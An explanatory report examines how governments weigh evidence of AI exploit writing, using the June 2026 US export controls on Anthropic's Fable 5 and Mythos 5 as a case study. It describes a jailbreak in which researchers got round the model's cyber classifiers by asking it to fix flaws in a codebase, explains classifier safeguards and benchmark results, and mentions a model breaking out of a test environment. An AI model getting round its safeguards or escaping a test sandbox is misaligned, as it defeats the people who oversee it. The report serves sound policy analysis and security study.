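# How governments should weigh evidence of exploit generation when restricting access to AI models

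## Exploits, AI models and the power to restrict access

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can find flaws in a program and write code that exploits them. This skill can help engineers repair the program or criminals break into it. Governments have begun to treat it as a reason to control who may use the strongest models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the step as unprecedented. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

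Whether restricting access to a model makes sense depends on what the model did, for whom and under what conditions. The terms "crash", "exploit" and "attack" need some care because they describe different achievements.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. (The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *vulnerability* more broadly to include weak security procedures.) Suppose that a popular web browser has had one for years, without anyone noticing, in the code that opens pictures. Every picture file includes its width and height, which the browser uses to calculate how much memory to set aside. For a few unusual sizes, the browser miscalculates and sets aside too little, so some of the picture's data overwrites other data that the browser keeps in adjacent memory.

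Then a researcher finds it, perhaps by reading the code or by running a fuzzer, a program that feeds the browser huge numbers of damaged files and records which ones make it crash. At this point she only suspects a flaw, so she builds a proof of concept, a small picture file that crashes the browser every time. The file shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but it gives her no control, and a victim who opened it would only lose some tabs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction: a proof of concept establishes that a bug is reproducible or reachable, but not that an attacker could do harm with it.

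An exploit is code, or a set of steps, that uses the vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants, such as running her own program on the victim's computer. To turn the crash into an exploit, our researcher has to make the spilled data overwrite something useful. She doesn't know where anything is in memory, because modern operating systems shuffle the layout to make attacks harder. So she uses the flaw to build what exploit writers call primitives, which are small, dependable operations such as reading or changing a chosen spot in memory. She needs several of these before she can redirect the browser to her own instructions. The exploit also has to work reliably, since a real attacker may get only one try.

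*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI models on flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. It divides exploitation into 16 capabilities on five tiers. Running the faulty line of code is on the lowest tier, causing a crash is one tier up, and full control of the process is at the top. Lee and Brumley object that many earlier tests counted a crash as success, which hides the difficult step from triggering a bug to building the primitives an exploit needs.

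Even a working exploit may give the researcher control of only a small part of the machine. Browsers run risky code in a sandbox, an isolated area with few rights over the rest of the system. To read the victim's files, she needs a second vulnerability that lets her out of the sandbox, and perhaps a third in the operating system that makes her an administrator. A series of exploits in which each enables the next is called an attack chain. Someone who wants to use the chain to rob a bank still has to choose targets, get an employee to open a malicious picture, avoid detection and move from that employee's computer to the ones that matter.

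Writing the exploit is the step that needs the most skill. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study by Anthropic staff, describe it as historically the step most limited by scarce expertise. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark from four research institutions with co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, say that it has remained difficult for human specialists through decades of research. The shortage was of people who could do the work, and those who could were often quick. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, found that people had developed more than 70% of the exploits in a collection studied at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in a month or less.

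Exploit writing worries governments more than bug finding does because the skill is scarcer, and a model that supplies it could enlarge the pool of capable attackers. Reports differ on how completely models supply it. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), an account from practice, reports that complex flaws in a hardened Linux system still required a human expert at critical steps, while *Aftershock* (2026) describes AI agents that used memory flaws to gain forbidden privileges on Android with the production defences switched on.

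### Known flaws, unknown flaws and the defender's exploit

The picture flaw is a zero-day until the browser's maker learns of it, because the maker has had no days to repair it. The Intercept (2017), reporting on the same RAND research, put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years, with about a quarter lasting a decade or longer and another quarter less than 18 months. Those figures come from a time when only people and older tools searched for flaws, so they are a poor guide to how long a flaw will stay hidden now.

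Once the maker publishes a repair, a flaw is known, and specialists call it an N-day. It remains dangerous because users install repairs late and attackers can compare the old version of the program with the new one to see what changed. Xiao and colleagues use the term "patch gap" for the interval between the repair's release and the point when everyone has updated. The labour of exploiting a known flaw used to give defenders some protection. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after the fix had come out, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 known flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. A government should distinguish known flaws from unknown ones because it has a remedy for known flaws that doesn't involve the AI model: getting the repair installed faster.

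Defenders write exploits as well. The browser's maker may want one for the picture flaw to learn how serious it is, whether to rush the repair and whether an existing protection would have stopped the attack. Wang and colleagues list roughly these defensive uses. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for an eligible flaw in Chrome's engine, and Lee and Brumley note that the offer covers known flaws too.

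Anthropic classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category for dangerous work that security professionals also do routinely. The company says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. Neither fact is visible in the exploit, and a chat request is weak evidence of either.

### What a model can do and what a user can get

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means that it runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and users send it requests over the internet. Hosting lets Anthropic place safeguards (training, filters, monitoring and access rules) between users and the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic trains the model to decline harmful requests. While the model is in use, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. When a classifier detects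 a cybersecurity request that it is meant to block, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also reviews patterns of use afterwards.

Classifiers make mistakes, so the developer has to choose which kind to prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers stop many requests that are probably innocent in order to let fewer harmful ones through. By the company's account, they are meant to block ransomware and exploit development outright. They also stop a large share of searches for flaws that other tools could find anyway, and are meant to leave debugging and installing patches alone.

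A model's underlying capability is what it can do with its safeguards removed, while its accessible capability is what a user can get from it as released. News of a test can easily blur the two. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show the difference because they are one underlying model sold as two products, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the launch. A member of the small group of cyber defenders with Mythos 5 can ask for an exploit and receive Mythos-level work, while a member of the public who sends the same request to Fable 5 should get a response from Opus 4.8.

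Published scores often measure what a model can do without safeguards. Wang and colleagues disabled safeguards in their main experiments, which is the right way to find the limit of a model's ability but shows little about what a subscriber could have obtained at the time. Conversely, an official who gets a refusal from the public product can't conclude that the model is harmless, because the refusal doesn't show what someone could do with a stolen copy or a way around the safeguards.

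A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow bypass unlocks one blocked behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made immune to every bypass.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, so anyone can run it on their own machines and no one can withdraw it. Filters on the developer's servers don't affect copies run elsewhere. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this loss of control.

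### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models first and with the fullest access. They also have a commercial interest in the results, since frightening ones advertise a powerful model and reassuring ones about safeguards support its release. Anthropic says that engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, for an exploit overnight and woke to a working one. This may well be true, but it is a company's claim about its own product and staff.

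The two government bodies that matter most here are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also imposed the export controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers have tested Fable 5's safeguards, and AISI had a brief window to test the model before its launch. AISI has also tested a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Ding and Anderson report broke out of one of AISI's test environments.

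Private firms play several roles. Some do red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak points. Developers usually hire these firms. Others are partners or customers with their own researchers, such as Amazon, whose staff found the bypass of Fable 5 that preceded the June order. Developers also attract freelancers through bug bounties, which are open offers of payment for reported weaknesses.

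Academic and other independent researchers have the least commercial stake and the least access. They can measure a hosted model's underlying capability only if the developer switches off its safeguards. Lee and Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University (Brumley also works at the security company Bugcrowd), included Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement. Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Verifying transcripts is a real check, but a weaker one than running the model themselves.

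### Ways to restrict access

Restrictions range from blocking a single function to removing the whole model. Developers can adopt most of them voluntarily, and governments can request or order them.

Blocking a function is the narrowest restriction. The developer tightens a classifier or weakens the model's ability before release, as Tencent did with the cyber functions of its Hy4 model. Xiaojian Li, founder of the security firm Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive material from the training data a good balance of cost and effect, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Everyone keeps the rest of the model, but defenders lose the blocked function along with attackers.

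User verification is meant to restore access for security professionals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets them do work that the company blocks for other users. How well verification works depends on the quality of the checks, since a criminal can pose as a penetration tester or steal a tester's account.

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to some users before others. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which went to selected defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. The head start is meant to let them find and repair flaws. It helps if the repairs reach ordinary computers before attackers get a comparable model.

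Under a licensing requirement, the developer needs the state's permission before it supplies the model to certain people or places. The June letter to Anthropic imposed such a requirement, and Mayer Brown notes that it covered any foreign person worldwide, including the company's own foreign employees. China's draft of 16 October would restrict or prohibit exports of 40 technologies, including AI, but Infobae stresses that it is not yet in force.

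Withdrawal removes everyone's access to the model. It can also result from a narrower order. When Anthropic was told to exclude foreign nationals immediately, it shut out all users because it could not verify nationality in real time. Withdrawal requires a hosted model. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, which leaves withdrawal and most of the other options available.

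### What a government has to decide

When officials receive a report that a model has written an exploit, they have six questions to answer. Evidence that settles one is often not enough to answer the others.

1. Can the model do it? This concerns underlying capability, and the answer depends on whether the model crashed a program or took control of one with its normal defences running.
2. Can users reach it? A result obtained with safeguards off, or through a bypass, has to be translated into what people can get from the released product, and which people.
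3. Does it add to existing tools? The relevant quantity is counterfactual uplift, what an attacker can do with the model beyond what the same attacker could do with tools already available. Those tools, together with the other models and skills to hand, are the baseline. If a free scanner finds the picture flaw, a model that also finds it adds little.
4. For how long would a restriction help? A rival's model or an open-weight one may offer the same ability within months, and the benefit of the delay depends on what defenders do with it.
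5. How sure must the government be? The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before an authority may act on it. The burden of proof settles which side must produce that evidence, and loses if it fails to.
6. Which measure fits? Evidence of one narrow bypass might justify a tighter classifier and still fall far short of justifying withdrawal.

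## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government restricted Fable 5 about a day after hearing of a bypass of the model. Most accounts of that day come from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the companies, who disagree about who asked whom for what. The most reliable evidence is two letters from the Commerce Department and two public statements from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake.

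### Before the launch

Anthropic and the administration were already in dispute. In March, the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons. The company challenged the designation in court.

A second dispute concerned Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been giving to selected defenders since April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when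 the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report may explain the timing of the order better than why officials wanted one.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners.

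Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports, citing a source close to Anthropic, that the company told officials the release date several times and that they did not object. Anthropic also says that the US government, Britain's AISI and private firms helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch.

### Amazon's warning

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found and documented a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, since it stood to lose money if Fable 5 went off sale. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, offers Anthropic's models through its cloud business and was among the first Glasswing partners.

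Accounts differ on how the finding reached the White House. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company promptly notified Anthropic. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then brought up the bypass on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's leading models.

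In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon had run its tests at the White House's request. The difference matters a little, because a warning that an investor volunteers against its own interest is more persuasive than one that officials sought. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's counsel on security risks and that it does not share the details. That statement fits the Politico source's version slightly better but doesn't confirm it.

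At least five companies besides Amazon also called between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, described Jassy as "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that a separate researcher's claim to have bypassed Fable 5 had also alarmed officials. None of these outlets reported what the other companies had found or whether they had tested anything themselves, so the calls add little weight to Amazon's report.

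### Friday 12 June

White House officials asked the NSA to help review the finding. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). A White House official told Politico that the administration felt it had "proof". Neither outlet reported whether the NSA had tried the technique itself or only assessed Amazon's account of it.

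Senior officials, among them Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, met to discuss the response. They then sought out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who joined three calls with about half a dozen officials. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that would get around all of the model's safeguards. The officials urged him to take Fable 5 down voluntarily and work with them on the problem. He asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

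A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the White House had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. A source at the company told Axios that the demand came at 1 p.m. Eastern time.

Both accounts could be partly true. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after a 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired, which left time for argument. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours talking to Anthropic early on Friday, but a person close to the company told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and a quarter. The early talks may have been with other executives, whom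 Anthropic offered in the meantime.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a licence for any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties but did not specify the security concern. The main rule he cited is about military-intelligence uses, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it an odd choice. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut both models off for everyone.

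The order was very broad for its purpose. Anthropic's own rules already blocked foreign adversaries, as Axios noted, so most of the people the order newly excluded were allies, foreign residents and, once Anthropic had withdrawn the models, Americans. Some specialists who favour export controls on advanced AI were puzzled. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" and that it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament and former minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model.

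### What was in the Amazon report

Few of the people who argued about Amazon's report in public had read it. Anthropic had, and the officials who sent the findings to the NSA presumably had too. Anthropic also gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and an expert on how companies handle reports of software flaws. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's report.

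By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Such code is sensible for testing safeguards because the researchers already know what flaws it contains. It shows much less about whether the model could find a flaw that nobody knew about, which is the ability that made Mythos frightening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it.

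Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that in one case the model also produced code showing how the flaw could be exploited. Moussouris's post mentions only scripts for testing repairs. Both descriptions may refer to the same code, since a script that checks a repair usually has to try to trigger the flaw. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes her elsewhere as saying that such scripts could be turned into a proof of concept.

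Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, also thought that proofs of concept had alarmed the White House. He told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains, and that Amazon was not claiming to have made Fable 5 search something as large as the Linux kernel for all its bugs (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). If Moussouris is right about who had read the report, Stamos had not. Still, none of these descriptions mentions an exploit that took control of a program with its normal defences running.

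Anthropic's first public statement made the finding sound less serious than its second did. On 12 June, the company wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it did not mention any exploit code. It first mentioned the code in its 30 June statement, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Perhaps the company learned of the code only then, or had thought it too trivial to mention.

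### The government's case

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasoning. He posted it on X the day after the order, as his understanding from conversations with people inside and outside government. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a bypass of the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused.

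Anthropic had made much of this argument itself. It had said for months that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. One official told Politico that they were baffled that he would not take the system down over a known security problem. If Anthropic was right about the model's capabilities, only the safeguards protected the public from a very dangerous tool, so a credible report of a flaw in them deserved an urgent response.

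The same reasoning explains why the order did not cover Anthropic's rivals, some of whose models had looser safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models did not meet the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. So officials were judging Fable 5 largely by its underlying capability. They were worried about what else it might be able to do without its safeguards, and pointing out that other models could also do what Amazon had reported did not address that worry.

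The weakest part of the administration's argument is the inference that a flaw in the safeguards gave users access to everything the safeguards restricted. WIRED's sources said the administration believed users could effectively reach Mythos's more powerful cyber capabilities, and Sacks wrote of a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon. The published descriptions of Amazon's findings don't show that users gained this level of access. The NSA may have had better evidence, but officials did not publish any at the time.

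Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would never have happened had it moved to fix the bypass or pause access. A senior official spoke of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This complaint is fair if Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem. If the 90-minute deadline was real, it had no such chance, because training and testing a new classifier takes far longer, and it could comply in time only by withdrawing the models.

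The news outlet Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that the government had suspicions about a China-linked group, but other outlets differed on what those suspicions were. Nolan wrote that officials suspected the group had already used the bypass that Amazon discovered, while Tom's Hardware wrote that they suspected it had gained access to Mythos. Use of the bypass would be evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, but access to Mythos might be unrelated to them. Nolan adds that Semafor could not say what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the bypass.

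### Anthropic's case

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic complained that the government had given it "only verbal evidence" of a potential bypass. This is a reasonable complaint about procedure, since a company can't easily answer or repair something that officials won't show it. But in the same paragraph, Anthropic says it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

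Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that no tester had found a universal one. It had never promised more than this, and had warned at launch that every safeguard in the industry was open to narrow bypasses. It planned to keep bypasses narrow, make universal ones hard to develop, and watch for abuse. To help detect abuse, it had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked. Anthropic also argued that the finding gave attackers nothing new, because publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It later reported reruns on several models that supported this argument.

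Anthropic also argued that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no frontier developer could release anything. This follows if narrow bypasses are as common as Anthropic says. Officials could reply that they meant the rule only for models at Mythos's level, and in June they thought only one such model existed.

Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted the process to be set out in law, transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It had strong commercial reasons to play down the finding. Investors had just valued the company at $965 billion, it had filed for a stock-market listing, and its newest product was off the market. Its claims about what Amazon found are specific enough for others to check, so they are better evidence than its assurances that the safeguards were strong.

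### Moussouris and the open letter

Moussouris thought the behaviour in the report wasn't a bypass. In her view, the researchers had only got the model to repair flaws, explain why the repairs mattered and write tests to confirm that they worked, all of which defenders need a model to do. She called the order hasty and heavy-handed, and predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

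She was well qualified to judge. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and spent years on the US expert group that renegotiated international export controls on intrusion software. The first version of those controls had inadvertently covered ordinary defensive work. However, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she wrote as a campaigner against the order. Her argument also leaves aside a point Kahn (2026) makes in *'Fix this code'*, that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in other people's code.

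Her review did not persuade the White House. Kahn cites an Axios article in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement might have made matters worse. The administration's reaction to her has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

Stamos organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that it had more than 40 signatures on the evening of Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. The 126 signatories that SC Media counted at one point included at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, and offered this as a sign of how strongly they felt. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what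 Amazon found, though it is good evidence of what security professionals need from AI models.

The signers wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good", and that several other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi, could do the kind of code review described in Amazon's report. They thought Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so the order took tools from defenders but not from adversaries. They asked for rules written with scientific advice and through a democratic process, transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems, and restrictions that go no further than safety requires, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*.

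SC Media also found critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some signers of playing down capabilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself. He also said most defenders could not get Mythos's cyber capabilities anyway, because Glasswing was closed to them.

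Korman has a point. The signers say both that Fable 5 was not uniquely good and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". If other models do the same work nearly as well, defenders lost about as little from the order as attackers did. The signers' joke about how often Fable 5 refused security questions also suggests that defenders weren't getting much out of it. The Glasswing partners had a stronger complaint, because they lost Mythos 5, which did answer such questions, over a report about the safeguards on a different product. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", which is hard to reconcile with "not uniquely good".

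### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington over the weekend and met officials from CAISI and Cairncross's office at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but the talks ended without a result. A person briefed on the talks told WIRED that the department was willing to let Fable 5 return, but probably only once Anthropic had fully resolved the concerns about bypasses. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could get around. Many AI security specialists say nobody knows how to build such guardrails.

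Access to Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that a model reaches someone it was not meant for, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

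Fable 5 stayed restricted for four more days. Freeing Mythos 5 first, although it was less protected, makes sense if the government cared mainly about who had access. Officials knew who was on the Mythos 5 list, whereas anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, so preventing its misuse depended on the safeguards.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The broader group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad, still had to wait while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

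The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. By the company's figures, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many, so outsiders can't tell whether the change was worthwhile. Moussouris was half right. Anthropic did find a way to block the behaviour, but the classifier also hinders ordinary programmers and defenders, as she had predicted.

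If officials did demand guardrails without holes, they settled for much less, because blocking one reported technique with a trained classifier is little evidence that the next one will be blocked. Anthropic still maintained that the behaviour it was now blocking had been routine defensive work, but it had reasons to give way. Bove notes that the company relied on federal contracts and that an open fight with the administration could have harmed its stock-market listing.

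Along with the classifier, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with help from its engineers, and to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses. It also promised to set aside computing power and staff for joint research, monitor bypass-reporting channels around the clock, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had referred to a commitment on protocols, standards and releases without giving details, so it is unclear how much of this the government had required.

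### The official reasons

On 18 June, while the models were still offline, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had required, which technical evaluations and red-team reports it had relied on, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts behind their concern and a chance to fix it. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hear classified material in private.

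Jeffrey Kessler answered some questions about the order in July, at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, and had joined some of the calls with Amodei. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for this kind of assessment.

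His answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. The press accounts of 12 June describe the NSA checking the bypass and do not mention CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI may have put it more cautiously. An evaluation of the model's dissemination could also have covered more than the safeguards, such as the underlying capability or the risk of theft. But if Anthropic's paraphrase is fair, the office that Kessler named as the government's assessor thought well of the safeguards whose failure was supposed to justify the order.

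Kessler also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order. Export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but he said that letters like the one to Anthropic do not require the same process. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler pointed to the president's executive order of 2 June, under which developers may share new models with officials up to 30 days before release. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not share it voluntarily.

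## What tests of exploit writing show

Kessler said that the June order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The strength of such evidence depends on the tests used, and tests of exploit writing vary widely in difficulty. In the easiest, the model reproduces a flaw that is already public. In others, it has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, find unknown flaws, or take over a simulated network.

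### Reproducing a known vulnerability

Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 18 recently repaired flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs web-page code. For each flaw, the model received the published repair, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two builds of the engine, one from before the repair and one from after it. The model passed if it wrote a proof-of-concept file that crashed only the older build, since a file that crashes both triggers a different bug. With three tries per flaw, Mythos Preview passed on 14 of the 18.

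Seeing the patch helps the model a lot, but that is fair in a test of N-days, because real attackers can read the patch too. The result doesn't show whether the model could have found the flaw without the patch, or done anything worse than cause a crash. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, has the same limits. Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the flaws at the first attempt, according to *Claude Mythos Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's figures on the personal blog harshitrathod.pages.dev. Amazon's tests of Fable 5, as Moussouris described them, were closer to this design than to any of the harder ones.

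A model may also have read about a known flaw during training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's main technical account, that the model referred to published exploit walkthroughs in a few cases when they asked it to attack known Linux flaws. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing flaws that became public after the model's training data ends, as Xiao and colleagues did for Windows.

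Some studies use a weaker test than whether an exploit causes a crash. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 17 models draft exploits from public records and used an AI judge to score the drafts against eight criteria. They report that extra training raised a small open-weight model's score for exploit quality by over 42.5%, but officials can't tell from this how many of the drafts would work.

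### Writing a working exploit

Researchers usually test for a real exploit by hiding a secret that the model can read only if it has taken control of the target. Wang and colleagues did this for 898 flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. For each one, the model got the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggered it, and had one two-hour attempt. With common protections switched off, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. When the researchers switched the protections on and had each model retry the flaws it had exploited, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

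Those totals count only exploits that used the assigned flaw. When exploits of any flaw are counted, Mythos Preview captured the secret on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210 with the protections off, often through a different flaw they found while working on the assigned one. The stricter count is better for comparing models on the same problem, but a government worried about break-ins should probably give more weight to the looser count, on which the two models are nearly level.

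The comparison also wasn't quite like for like, because Mythos Preview had some extra instructions. Only one judge, an AI agent running on Anthropic's software, checked its results, while two AI judges checked most other models' results and humans settled their disagreements. The Anthropic judge agreed with human reviewers on 56 of the 58 cases the researchers compared and gave undeserved credit in the other two. Correcting for errors at that rate would take only a few exploits off Mythos Preview's total.

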